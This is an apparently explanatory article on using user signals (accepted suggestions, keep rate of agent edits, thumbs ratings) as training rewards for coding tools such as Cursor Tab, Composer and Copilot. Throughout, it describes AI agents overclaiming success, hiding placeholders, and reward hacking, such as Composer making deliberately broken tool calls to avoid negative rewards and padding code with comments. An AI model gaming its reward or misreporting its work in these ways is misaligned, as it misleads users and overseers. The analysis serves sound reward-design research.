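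A company could estimate *d* for its own product by auditing a random sample of sessions in which the agent claimed success, identifying the false claims independently of the users, and recording when each user found out. Suppose, for illustration, that the audit finds 100 false claims, of which users discover 12 within a day and 35 within a week. Then *d* is 0.12 for a one-day reward window and 0.35 for a one-week window. If the threshold is 0.3, overclaiming earns more reward than a candid report under the one-day window but less under the one-week window.

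## Accepted suggestions as a reward

Cursor trained its Tab model on accepted and rejected suggestions, which makes Tab the clearest public example of a product signal used as a reward. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. Jain described the training in September 2025, when Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

Published research on code completion mostly uses rewards other than accepted suggestions. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes systems that compare a completion with existing reference code, for example by measuring how similar the two texts are. This kind of reward can be computed without users, unlike Cursor's, which needs a constant supply of them.

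### The threshold for showing a suggestion

In Jain's simplified example, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the user accepts with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model earns most by showing suggestions above that level and staying silent otherwise. A builder who wants a different threshold, *t*, can pay 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection:

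(1 − *t*)*p* − *t*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *t*.

Jain offers 25% only as an illustration. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) derives a threshold from the programmer's time. Showing a suggestion uses the time needed to check it, plus any wait for it to appear. Accepting it saves the difference between the time to write the code by hand and the time to tidy up the suggestion. The threshold is the time used divided by the time saved. With invented times of 3 seconds to check, 15 to write and 3 to tidy up, it is 3 / (15 − 3), or 25%. These times are hard to predict for any particular suggestion, and the paper's best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time.

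Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility that Tab will jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. Size matters because *p* − *t* gives the same reward for one word as for a whole function if users are equally likely to accept either. Suppose users would accept a ten-line block 40% of the time but its first line alone 80% of the time. With *t* at 25%, the average reward is 0.15 for the block and 0.55 for the single line, after which the model can suggest the next line.

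*When to Show a Suggestion?* tests this tendency with a model trained on Copilot data to predict acceptance. The model scored fragments of correct solutions to 164 Python problems, from the first token (a word or piece of a word) up to the full solution. When the prompt already contained a line or more of the solution, the top-scoring fragment was at most a fifth of the full length for over 60 problems, and a single token for at least 40. This pattern did not appear when the prompt contained only the problem description. Part of the effect may come from the training data, since Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions.

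Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, show one way to include size. They worked on ordinary text such as messages. Their reward for a suggestion of *n* characters averages

*n*(*p* − α) − β,

where α is the cost of reading each character and β is the fixed cost of glancing at the suggestion, both measured against the time it takes to type a character. Showing it therefore pays when *p* exceeds α + β/*n*. With their default costs, a one-character suggestion needs a 19% chance of acceptance and a ten-character one only 9%, because it saves more typing. When they tested nine people, though, the cost of looking at a suggestion didn't depend on its length, so a builder should measure such costs before relying on them.

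### From reactions to an update

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a method that estimates how to change the model's weights to increase its average reward. Let *x* be the situation (the code and the cursor's position), *y* what the model does there (make a particular suggestion or show nothing), π(*y* | *x*) the probability that it does so, and *R* the reward. The average reward, *J*, then changes with the weights according to

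∇*J* = E[*R*(*x*, *y*) × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)].

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest, and E stands for an average over situations and outputs. For each output, the training program computes the change to the weights that would have made it more likely and multiplies that change by the reward. It then averages the results. This makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. Silence has a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the average, but it becomes more common when rejections make suggestions rarer.

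Suppose the model makes a suggestion 60 times out of 100 in one recurring situation, and users accept it 6 times. The 6 acceptances add 4.5 to the reward and the 54 rejections subtract 13.5, for a total of −9. After the update, the model makes that suggestion slightly less often.

The formula holds only for on-policy data, so each update needs data from the current model. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect that data, which allows at most 12 to 16 updates a day. At that pace, if a user accepts a line in the afternoon and it breaks a test the next morning, the model has already been rewarded for it.

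Rejection is harder to define than acceptance, and Jain doesn't say how Cursor defines it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source reproduction that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit. This rule counts a suggestion as rejected even if the programmer likes it and types it out by hand. RLinf didn't have enough real users for the experiment, so it used a language model to score the completions. The trained model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. This suggests that the training loop works, but the experiment didn't test human acceptance as a reward.

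### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes over equal amounts of use, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01.

The main gain was fewer rejections. Suppose users accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 75 (Cursor hasn't published the actual rate). In the same amount of use, the new model would make 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 25 and reject about 54. The example reward rises from 0 to about 5.5, almost entirely because of fewer rejections. Programmers benefit from fewer distractions, but these figures don't show that the accepted code got any better.

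GitHub reported similar changes for three 2025 releases of Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature that proposes changes to existing code. The last column of the table is calculated on the same assumption, that the reported changes are relative and measured over equal use.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
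| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub's May and November releases look much like Cursor's, but GitHub describes a different reward. A large reasoning model graded each suggested edit, partly on how easy the change was to read on screen. GitHub also trained on more examples where the right action was to suggest nothing. A company can therefore get fewer suggestions and a higher acceptance rate without using acceptance as a reward. Acceptance still influenced which models GitHub released, since it was one of the measures in the A/B tests. GitHub tried nearly thirty candidates over the summer before finding one good enough to replace the May model.

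A higher acceptance rate can also mean that users lose suggestions they would have accepted. *When to Show a Suggestion?* describes a filter that hides suggestions users seem unlikely to accept. In one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of past suggestions, of which users had rejected 91.3%. The paper estimates that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%, but warns that this estimate is probably too high. Its figures imply a rate of about 38%. Of every 100 suggestions, the filter would have removed about 4.6 that users accepted, leaving 17.9 acceptances out of the 47.1 suggestions still shown. Users would have lost a fifth of the suggestions they accepted, while the acceptance rate rose by more than two-thirds.

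### A judgement made at a glance

Early studies of Copilot help explain what an acceptance means, though they involved much weaker models and shorter suggestions than programmers use now. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users with their usage records. Of the measures tested, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with how productive users felt. But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity.

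Users often changed completions after accepting them. On average, 64% of a user's accepted completions were unchanged after 30 seconds. After ten minutes, 46% were unchanged and 76% were at least mostly intact. The share unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough template can help as much as a correct but obvious line. If so, a reward that counts every edit as a failure would penalize some useful completions.

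People also accept code before checking it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines: Modeling User Behavior and Costs in AI-Assisted Programming*, had 21 programmers watch recordings of their own Copilot sessions and label what they had been doing. One label, "Deferring Thought For Later", was for accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it and planning to verify it later. Programmers can have sensible reasons for doing this. Copilot showed suggestions in a single colour, so a programmer might accept one to read it with the editor's usual code colouring. A programmer might also accept several one-line suggestions and then judge them together.

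Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion depends heavily on what they are doing at the time. *When to Show a Suggestion?* reports that a model using only usage records predicted acceptance or rejection with 61.9% accuracy, and that adding the programmer's own label for what they were doing raised this to 83.6%. A reward based on acceptance doesn't account for this, so it can credit a suggestion for arriving when the programmer was inclined to accept.

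Acceptance rates may also not reflect how much a tool helps. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 243 participants, most of them students, to program with one of several models or with none. Participants generally finished tasks faster with models that scored better on coding benchmarks. Their acceptance rates were related to how helpful they found the model, but not necessarily to how well they performed. Sessions lasted only 35 minutes and involved small, self-contained tasks, so the result may not apply to people working on their own projects.

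### Counting the characters that stay

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, published in October 2025, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later concluded that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it now also counts accepted-and-retained characters, meaning characters that users accept and then leave in the code. A one-word suggestion adds little to this count, and code that the user soon deletes adds nothing. The model GitHub released in autumn 2025 increased accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

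GitHub doesn't say how long a character must stay to count as retained. It says it uses the measure in its A/B tests, but not whether the measure is part of the training reward. Retention is easier to interpret for a short completion than for an agent's much larger edits, because the user has usually seen all of the completion.

Measures that grow with length can reward padding. An early version of GitHub's model, trained with reinforcement learning, produced overlong completions padded with comments, the explanatory notes that programmers write in code. GitHub calls this reward hacking and dealt with it by penalising unnecessary comments, but doesn't say what the original reward contained. Comments don't normally affect whether code runs, so users have little reason to delete them, and a reward based on retained characters would count the padding as useful work.

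### When the tool stays silent

Cursor learns whether a user wanted a suggestion only when Tab shows it, so it can't tell whether a suggestion would have helped when Tab showed nothing. This is selective feedback, in which a system learns about an action only when it takes it. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, warn that rewarding visible acceptances favours moments when users accept easily and may overlook people who could have benefited.

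The size of the problem depends on how often the model still tries. In a simple policy that shows a given suggestion with probability *s*, an update changes the log-odds of showing it in proportion to

*s*(1 − *s*)(*p* − *t*).

Suppose users would accept a suggestion 60% of the time, but the model has wrongly learned to make it only 1% of the time. Updates push the model in the right direction, but about 25 times more weakly than if it made the suggestion half the time. If *s* falls to 0, it never recovers. The formula also slows correction when the model wrongly makes a suggestion 99% of the time, but that mistake leaves many rejections in the logs, while nothing in the logs shows when the model wrongly withheld a suggestion.

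One remedy is to show some suggestions at random, even when the model predicts a rejection, and to record the probability of showing each one. Analysts can then estimate how a different policy would have performed. This does little harm when the suggestion is a line of grey text, but it still interrupts people with suggestions they probably don't want.

Another remedy is to base the reward on what users do anyway. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a Copilot model that predicts where in a file the programmer will edit next. In an A/B test, an early version increased the amount of code written through next edit suggestions by 23%, but users rejected its distant suggestions more often than ordinary ones. The team then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for predicting locations close to where the user's cursor eventually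 went and penalising unnecessary jumps. The new version further increased the amount of code written through suggestions and reduced rejections, though the post gives no figures for either change.

Recorded cursor movements can be used to score a tool's decision to suggest nothing, as well as its suggestions, because they show whether the programmer stayed in place or went to edit elsewhere. They don't show whether the programmer would have welcomed help getting there. If the tool was making suggestions during the recording, the programmer may have made some of those movements in response to them.

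### Completions come without a report

Tab learned to hold back suggestions that users were unlikely to accept, which aren't always the wrong ones. Its restraint therefore doesn't show that an acceptance reward can teach an agent to be candid about its limits. Under the example reward, a faulty line that looks right and has a 90% chance of acceptance earns 0.65 on average, while a correct line with a 10% chance earns −0.15.

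Tab can also abstain without anyone noticing, for a reward of exactly 0. An agent that has left 6 of 40 files unconverted is expected to tell the user something, and admitting the gap can lower its reward. Giving a reward of 0 for abstaining therefore doesn't protect an agent from being penalised for admitting that its work is unfinished.

Code completions don't come with a report of the work done, so Cursor's and GitHub's results can't show whether a false claim of success would raise acceptance. The nearest equivalent is a false comment in the suggested code, such as one stating that a function handles empty input when it doesn't. GitHub found that training had produced too many comments, but it doesn't report whether any were false.

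## Surviving agent edits as a reward

An agent's completion report can affect the keep rate that Cursor tracks by influencing whether users leave the agent's edits alone. Heule and Katz treat a low keep rate as a sign that users had to correct the agent's work or ask it to try again.

### Computing keep rate

If an agent proposes *n* changed lines, and *k*(*t*) of them are still there after time *t*, the keep rate is

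*K*(*t*) = *k*(*t*) / *n*.

Cursor discloses little beyond this fraction. Heule and Katz mention several fixed intervals but don't give their lengths, say which lines count, or explain what happens when code moves to another file. Anyone who builds such a reward has to decide all three.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab showed in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) that the choices made in measuring survival can change the result a great deal. They followed 644,177 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects, and varied nine aspects of the measurement. Many of the same difficulties arise for Cursor, although it can start tracking an edit as soon as the agent proposes it, while the study followed lines that had already entered each project's main code.

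Whoever defines the reward must decide what *n* includes. Cursor's reference to "proposed" changes suggests that an edit the user immediately rejects counts as not kept. Deletions also need a rule, such as counting a deletion as surviving if nobody restores the line. If only added lines count, deletions don't affect the reward, whether the agent removes 300 lines of dead code or 300 lines the program needed.

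Tool-generated files should usually be left out, because projects replace them entirely. When Rahman and colleagues included generated files and copies of outside libraries, the share of human-written lines that later changed rose from 25.0% to 46.5%. Most of the added lines came from a single file.

The builder also has to follow each line as the code around it changes. Tracking by line number is unreliable because inserting one line at the top of a file shifts everything below it. After checking about 300 lines by hand, Rahman and colleagues estimated that only 35.9% of the changes reported by line-number tracking were real. The share rose to 98.7% when they used Git, the standard tool for recording code history, to follow each line through moves and renames, and then confirmed that the line had changed.

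Even the better method missed some changes, often because the file contained another line with identical text. This could be a particular problem for placeholders, which are temporary stand-ins for unfinished code. A placeholder such as "return None" may appear many times in one file, so a tracker could match the line the user replaced to a remaining copy and miss the change.

Reformatting is easier to handle, because a builder can run the same formatter on both versions before comparing them. Only the spacing differed in 18.8% of the cases where a line's content changed. Rahman and colleagues also tested a looser rule that ignores any edit that leaves the program's structure intact. Using that rule in a reward would be risky. In their example, changing a discount from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't alter the structure, so an agent that had made up the first number would keep full credit after the user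 corrected it.

The builder must decide how much weight to give large edits. An earlier study, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab's *Will It Survive?* (2026), gives an example of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does.

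The reward also depends on how long the window is. In the open-source projects, 8% to 12% of lines had changed within two weeks of entering the main code, depending on who wrote them. After at least five months, 20% to 25% had changed. Most of these changes probably weren't repairs, since Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of the commits that modified the lines fixed a defect. A longer window therefore also lowers the agent's reward when users change their plans.

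### Thirty placeholders

Suppose an agent adds 200 lines, of which 30 are placeholders. If the agent discloses the placeholders in its completion report, the user rewrites those 30 lines, and the keep rate is 170 / 200, or 85%. If the agent reports that everything works, the keep rate is 100% until someone notices the placeholders.

Now let *d* be the noticing rate, and suppose that users who discover the placeholders rewrite only those 30 lines. The overclaim's average keep rate is then

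1 − 0.15*d*.

The overclaim averages more than 85% unless every user notices in time, and it still averages 86.5% when 90% of them do. The overclaim earns more reward because an agent that is found out loses only the lines it would have lost by being candid.

The candid report can have the higher average if users who feel misled discard more of the code. If they discard a share *r* of the 200 lines, the candid report averages higher when *d* is above 0.15 / *r*, which is 30% if they discard half the lines and 15% if they discard them all.

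The result also depends on when measurement starts. A user who reads about the placeholders may tell the agent to finish them. Under Heule and Katz's measure, replacing the placeholders would presumably still lower the keep rate. If the builder instead measures from the end of the session, the candid agent can finish the job and reach 100%.

Keep rate doesn't measure work that the agent never started. In the library move, the 6 unconverted files contain no agent edits for the user to undo, so keep rate covers only the other 34 files and could be 100% whether the agent admits the gap or hides it. Keep rate therefore gives the agent a reason to hide weak code that users would replace if they knew about it, but no reason to hide or admit missing work.

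### Training Composer on live use

Cursor hasn't said whether keep rate is part of Composer's reward. Jackson and colleagues say only that part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes. Cursor staff have discussed whether code "sticks around" as one possible signal, according to ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation and Agent-Based Development Tools* (2025), a vendor's summary of their discussion. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, declined to describe the reward for the model's main training but said that the live training uses signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an output.

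That main training takes place in simulated coding sessions. Live training comes later because, as Cassano explains, people won't use a bad model and so won't produce any feedback. It works in a cycle:

1. Cursor's editor records how users respond to the current version of the model. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. Cursor's data systems convert the responses into rewards.
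3. The training program uses the rewards to calculate a change to all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the updated model through a set of tests to look for regressions, meaning things it now does worse. They include CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users of Auto, the setting that chooses a model for them.

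The whole cycle takes about five hours, which limits how long the reward window can be. Jackson and colleagues say most interactions are short enough for Composer to get feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If Cursor waited a week to see whether the edit survived, the data would no longer be on-policy. Cassano expects the cycle to get longer as agents take on longer tasks.

Live training also makes it harder to compare two reports on the same job. In simulation, the model can attempt one task 16 or even 128 times, and the training program can compare the results, but a real user sees only one attempt. If overclaims get higher rewards than candid reports, the difference shows up only in an average over many users with different jobs, which is one reason live training needs large batches of data.

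Composer's simulated training can also affect what it reports as finished. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. The report doesn't explain how Cursor checks this, but if it checks only whether the agent has ticked off an item, the agent could avoid the penalty by ticking off unfinished work.

Another penalty applies to the effort a session takes. It depends on *x*, a weighted total that includes the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the length of its final message:

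*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)),

where *k* and *q* control the shape of the curve. Each further unit of *x* costs (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*), which falls as the session gets longer. A candid partial report usually takes more words than a claim that everything is finished, so it costs slightly more. After a long session, though, the extra sentences cost very little, and Cursor also gives rewards for good communication that could outweigh them.

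### The Composer 1.5 results

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5 among users of Auto.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These results suggest that live training helped, but they are hard to judge because the post omits sample sizes, margins of error, starting rates and how long an edit had to persist. It also leaves unclear whether the changes are relative or in percentage points.

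The number of users and projects in Cursor's test matters more than the number of edits, which is probably large enough. If the share of edits that persisted rose from 80% to 81.8%, a standard test would need about 7,300 independent edits per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cursor surely has far more edits than that, but edits by the same person in the same project are not independent. In one of Rahman and colleagues' comparisons, the margin of error became about 50 times larger once they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together.

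The faster responses also make the results harder to interpret. Some users may have complained less because they waited less, even if the code was no better.

Cursor also doesn't say whether Composer's completion reports became more or less accurate. Better code would make more edits persist and reduce complaints, but so would hiding more failures. Only an audit of finished jobs could separate these explanations.

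### Two ways around the penalty

The same post describes two cases of reward hacking during live training. One involved tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never received a negative reward.

This can happen even when broken tool calls earn no reward. When other responses to a difficult task get negative rewards, training makes them less likely. A response discarded for a broken tool call gets no penalty, so its share of the model's output grows. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

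A reward based on keep rate could have the same weakness. Suppose the builder discards every session in which the tracker loses the code, perhaps because the user deleted the branch (a separate line of work on the project). Users often delete a branch because the work was no good, so some of the agent's worst failures would be missing from the training data.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but their reward kept favouring questions even when it was already asking too many. Edits dropped as a result, which led Cursor to change the reward.

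Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a reverted edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. The agent then earns more on average by asking whenever the user is less than 50% likely to keep the edit. This threshold is similar to Tab's, but an agent that keeps asking questions leaves the user's job unfinished.

A reward based on surviving edits can therefore encourage an agent to do too little as well as to claim too much. In the example with 30 placeholders, an agent could get a 100% keep rate by hiding them or by writing only the other 170 lines. Rewarding the number of surviving lines instead would discourage tiny edits, but each hidden placeholder would then add slightly to the reward.

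Cursor doesn't explain how it changed the reward. Its technical report on Composer 2 describes a test for the opposite fault. In this test, the model gets questions it should answer without editing any code.

### Failures that users don't see

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but they argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. With real users, each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report, because they want their software to work and react badly when it doesn't.

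Simulated training has this problem. Cursor later reported that creating synthetic tasks at scale for Composer 2.5 could cause unexpected reward hacking. In one kind of task, the model rebuilds a feature that another agent has deleted, and its reward comes from the feature's tests, with no user to try out the result.

The argument about users is also convincing for failures they can see. If Composer reports a crash as fixed but the program crashes again a minute later, the user will probably complain or undo the edit before the reward window closes.

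The argument is much weaker when the failure is hard to see. Jackson and colleagues make it on the condition that the reward captures what users want. Users with a hidden placeholder in their code want it replaced, but the reward can't reflect that until they find the placeholder.

Both of Cursor's published hacks left clear traces in its records, one as broken tool calls and the other as a falling edit rate. A model that convincingly claims to have done more than it did might leave no such trace. The tests before each release could still catch the false claim, but only if they compare the model's final message with the work it did. The technical report lists tests of how Composer 2 handles ambiguous requests, instructions, unnecessary edits, code quality and interruptions, but it doesn't mention a test of whether the model accurately reports what it completed.

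Cursor expects longer tasks to produce clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That may be true when the outcome is easy to test. But a user who returns after several hours has more code to check, so they may rely more on the agent's completion report.

### What happens after a merge

Data from open-source projects show what happens to agents' code over a longer period. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from agents, adding the proposed changes to their main code. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 54.9% of the merged agent pull requests had a single commit, which suggests that nobody requested or made revisions.

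A merge is weak evidence that someone checked the work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. A rejection is also weak evidence of bad code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* attributes most rejections to the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which reports a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, concludes that the outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent's performance.

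Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for later pull requests that repaired merged agent work. These had to be labelled as fixes, change at least one of the same files and be merged within 30 days. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether each one really fixed the earlier change. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had one that passed this check.

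Agents' work still needed fixing more often than people's. Within the same projects and over the same period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The pull requests date from before August 2025, and agents have improved considerably since then, so the difference may have changed.

Half of the pull requests that received a fix within 30 days got their first one in the first week. A one-hour reward window would miss almost all of these fixes. The study also doesn't count failures that nobody found and fixed.

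Agent code nevertheless seems to survive about as long as human code, or longer. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tested the concern that projects merge agents' code quickly and soon replace it. GitClear, a company that analyses code histories, had reported that as AI assistants spread, people were reverting or updating a growing share of lines within two weeks of writing them. *Will It Survive?* found no sign that agent code changed sooner than human code in the same projects. When every pull request counted equally, an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a human's to change at any given moment.

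In their later study, this advantage looked less general. It held up fairly well for agents that developers supervise, mainly because of GitHub Copilot. For Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, whether its code did better or worse than human code depended on the method. With the method they consider soundest, they found no clear difference.

Code can survive well and still need more repairs, because many repairs only add what was missing. If an agent forgets to handle empty input, a programmer can insert a check without changing any of the original lines, so the keep rate stays at 100%. Faulty lines can also survive, and a reward based on keep rate would count them as successes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems detected by automated code checkers were still in the latest version of the project.

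None of these studies counts full reverts of agents' pull requests separately. The closest evidence is the slight fall in reversals at the company that He and colleagues studied. Such a count would still miss most repairs, since developers can often correct a few lines without removing the whole change.

In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, the same agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. A company that runs such an agent may therefore have records of both the original completion report and the later repair. It could use them to check whether the report disclosed the problem, though usually long after it had rewarded the work in a five-hour training cycle.

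## Thumbs ratings as a reward

A thumbs-up or a star rating usually covers an agent's completion report as well as its code. Seeing that a user left the code alone gives little evidence of what they thought of the report.

### Who rates, and when

Most users don't leave ratings. Only about 2% of the Google developers' conversations contained one, and Nam and colleagues think this is because developers have little reason to interrupt their work.

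A tool that asks for ratings gets more of them. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied OpenHands, an open-source coding agent whose web version showed a five-star scale each time the agent stopped working. Users rated about 5% of more than 36,000 sessions, giving a mean of 4.07 stars. Only 12.75% of the users who gave ratings rated more than one session. Users sent more messages in rated sessions than in unrated ones, but the two groups otherwise differed little on the features that Chen and colleagues compared.

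The stars appeared directly below the agent's last message. In Chen and colleagues' example, the agent calls the login system it built "production-ready" and thoroughly tested. A user who rates the work immediately has had no time to run the code, so they are partly rating the agent's description of it.

When a user discovers a failure late, they can end up giving the low rating to the wrong work. Suppose an agent overclaims and gets five stars. The user then finds the failure and asks for a repair. The agent makes the repair and reports it accurately, but the user is annoyed and gives two stars. If each rating applies to the work just before it, training rewards the overclaim and discourages the accurate report. Averaging the ratings over the session, as Chen and colleagues do when they compare agents, gives both reports the same 3.5 stars.

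### Sessions that nobody rated

The builder has to decide what a missing rating means. They can leave unrated sessions out or count them as neutral. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used data from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, whose users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, called a Love reaction. About 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers instead labelled those replies 1 and all others 0, so a reply that angered the user got the same label as one the user read and forgot.

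In an invented example, an agent ends 1,000 unfinished jobs with an overclaim and another 1,000 with a candid partial report. Of the users who get an overclaim, 300 notice, and 20% of those press thumbs-down. The other 700 are satisfied, and 4% of them press thumbs-up. Of the users who get a candid report, 400 are pleased, and 4% of them press thumbs-up. The other 600 are not pleased, and 4% of them press thumbs-down. Overclaims receive 28 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, and candid reports receive 16 and 24.

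| Treatment of unrated sessions | Overclaims | Candid partial reports |
|---|---|---|
| Left out; score is the share of ratings that are positive | 32% | 40% |
| Counted as 0, with +1 and −1 for ratings; score is the average | −0.032 | −0.008 |
| Counted as 0, like a thumbs-down; score is the share of sessions with a thumbs-up | 2.8% | 1.6% |

Candid reports score higher under the first two rules because users who feel misled are more likely to rate. The third rule ignores how likely users are to rate, so overclaims score higher under it.

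Chen and colleagues instead predict the missing ratings with a model trained on the rated sessions. Its inputs include the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent pushed code to a repository near the end of the session. They then use the real ratings to correct for the model's average error. When they compare agent versions, this method makes the margins of error nearly 40% narrower than in an ordinary A/B test. But the correction brings the predictions closer to users' opinions, which may rest on a false report from the agent.

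### Reward models and KTO

Training requires scores for new replies, including those no user has rated. One way to get them is to train a reward model, a second model that reads a conversation and predicts how the user would rate the reply. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples, oversampling loved replies until they made up 10% of the data. Given a random pair of one loved and one unloved reply, the reward model scored the loved one higher about 85% of the time. It appeared poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

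Reward models usually learn from people's comparisons of two replies to the same prompt, but a user who presses thumbs-up has normally seen only one. Han and colleagues tested whether this matters by taking a public set of paired comparisons, randomly discarding one reply from each pair and labelling the other good or bad. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies.

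That result may be too encouraging for coding agents. Han and colleagues discarded replies at random, so easy and hard prompts were equally likely to get a good label. Real users give more thumbs-up when the job was easy and the agent finished it, so a reward model can learn to favour any reply that claims success, as a simple comparison of logs would.

A company can also train on the ratings without building a reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only single replies labelled good or bad, which thumbs ratings provide.

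KTO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each labelled reply, it measures how much more or less likely the current model is to write that reply than the frozen copy. It compares this change with a reference point, which is an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the copy overall. Training pushes good replies above the reference point and bad ones below it. If the model makes a good reply more likely through a crude change that also alters much of its other behavior, the reference point rises too and the model gains nothing, so to improve it has to learn what distinguishes the good replies.

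Builders can also correct for an imbalance between good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. If there are ten bad examples for every good one, each good example then counts 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. They suggest giving the bad examples more total weight when avoiding bad outputs matters most, which could suit a builder worried about overclaims. KTO can also take its labels from users' replies and apply them to parts of a coding session.

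In KTO, an example has little effect on training once the model has become much more or much less likely than the frozen copy to produce that reply. This helps with stray ratings, because if the rest of the data has made a reply with a thumbs-up much less likely, the rating may be wrong. But if many users give a thumbs-up to the same sort of overclaim, their ratings reinforce one another, and KTO doesn't discount them as mistakes.

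### How much weight ratings need

OpenAI and Meta both combined ratings with other scores. Suppose a builder gives ratings a weight of *w* and the primary reward, which covers everything else, a weight of 1 − *w*. In this illustration, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on ratings, and an upbeat one scores 0.6 and 0.7. Their totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w* = 0.8 − 0.5*w*

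upbeat: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.7*w* = 0.6 + 0.1*w*.

The upbeat reply gets the higher reward once *w* is more than one third. This can happen even if the builder keeps the primary reward at full strength, because adding the ratings score at more than half strength gives ratings over a third of the total weight.

If the candid reply leads by *p* on the primary reward and the upbeat one leads by *r* on ratings, the upbeat reply wins when

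*w* > *p* / (*p* + *r*).

Here *p* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.4. If *p* were 0.02, ratings would need less than 5% of the weight to reverse the order. If the primary reward comes only from hidden tests of the code, as in the earlier comparison of two reports on the library move, *p* is 0, and any weight on ratings favours the report that users rate more highly.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI described a primary reward losing influence in much this way when it explained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, though it did not give the reward weights. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

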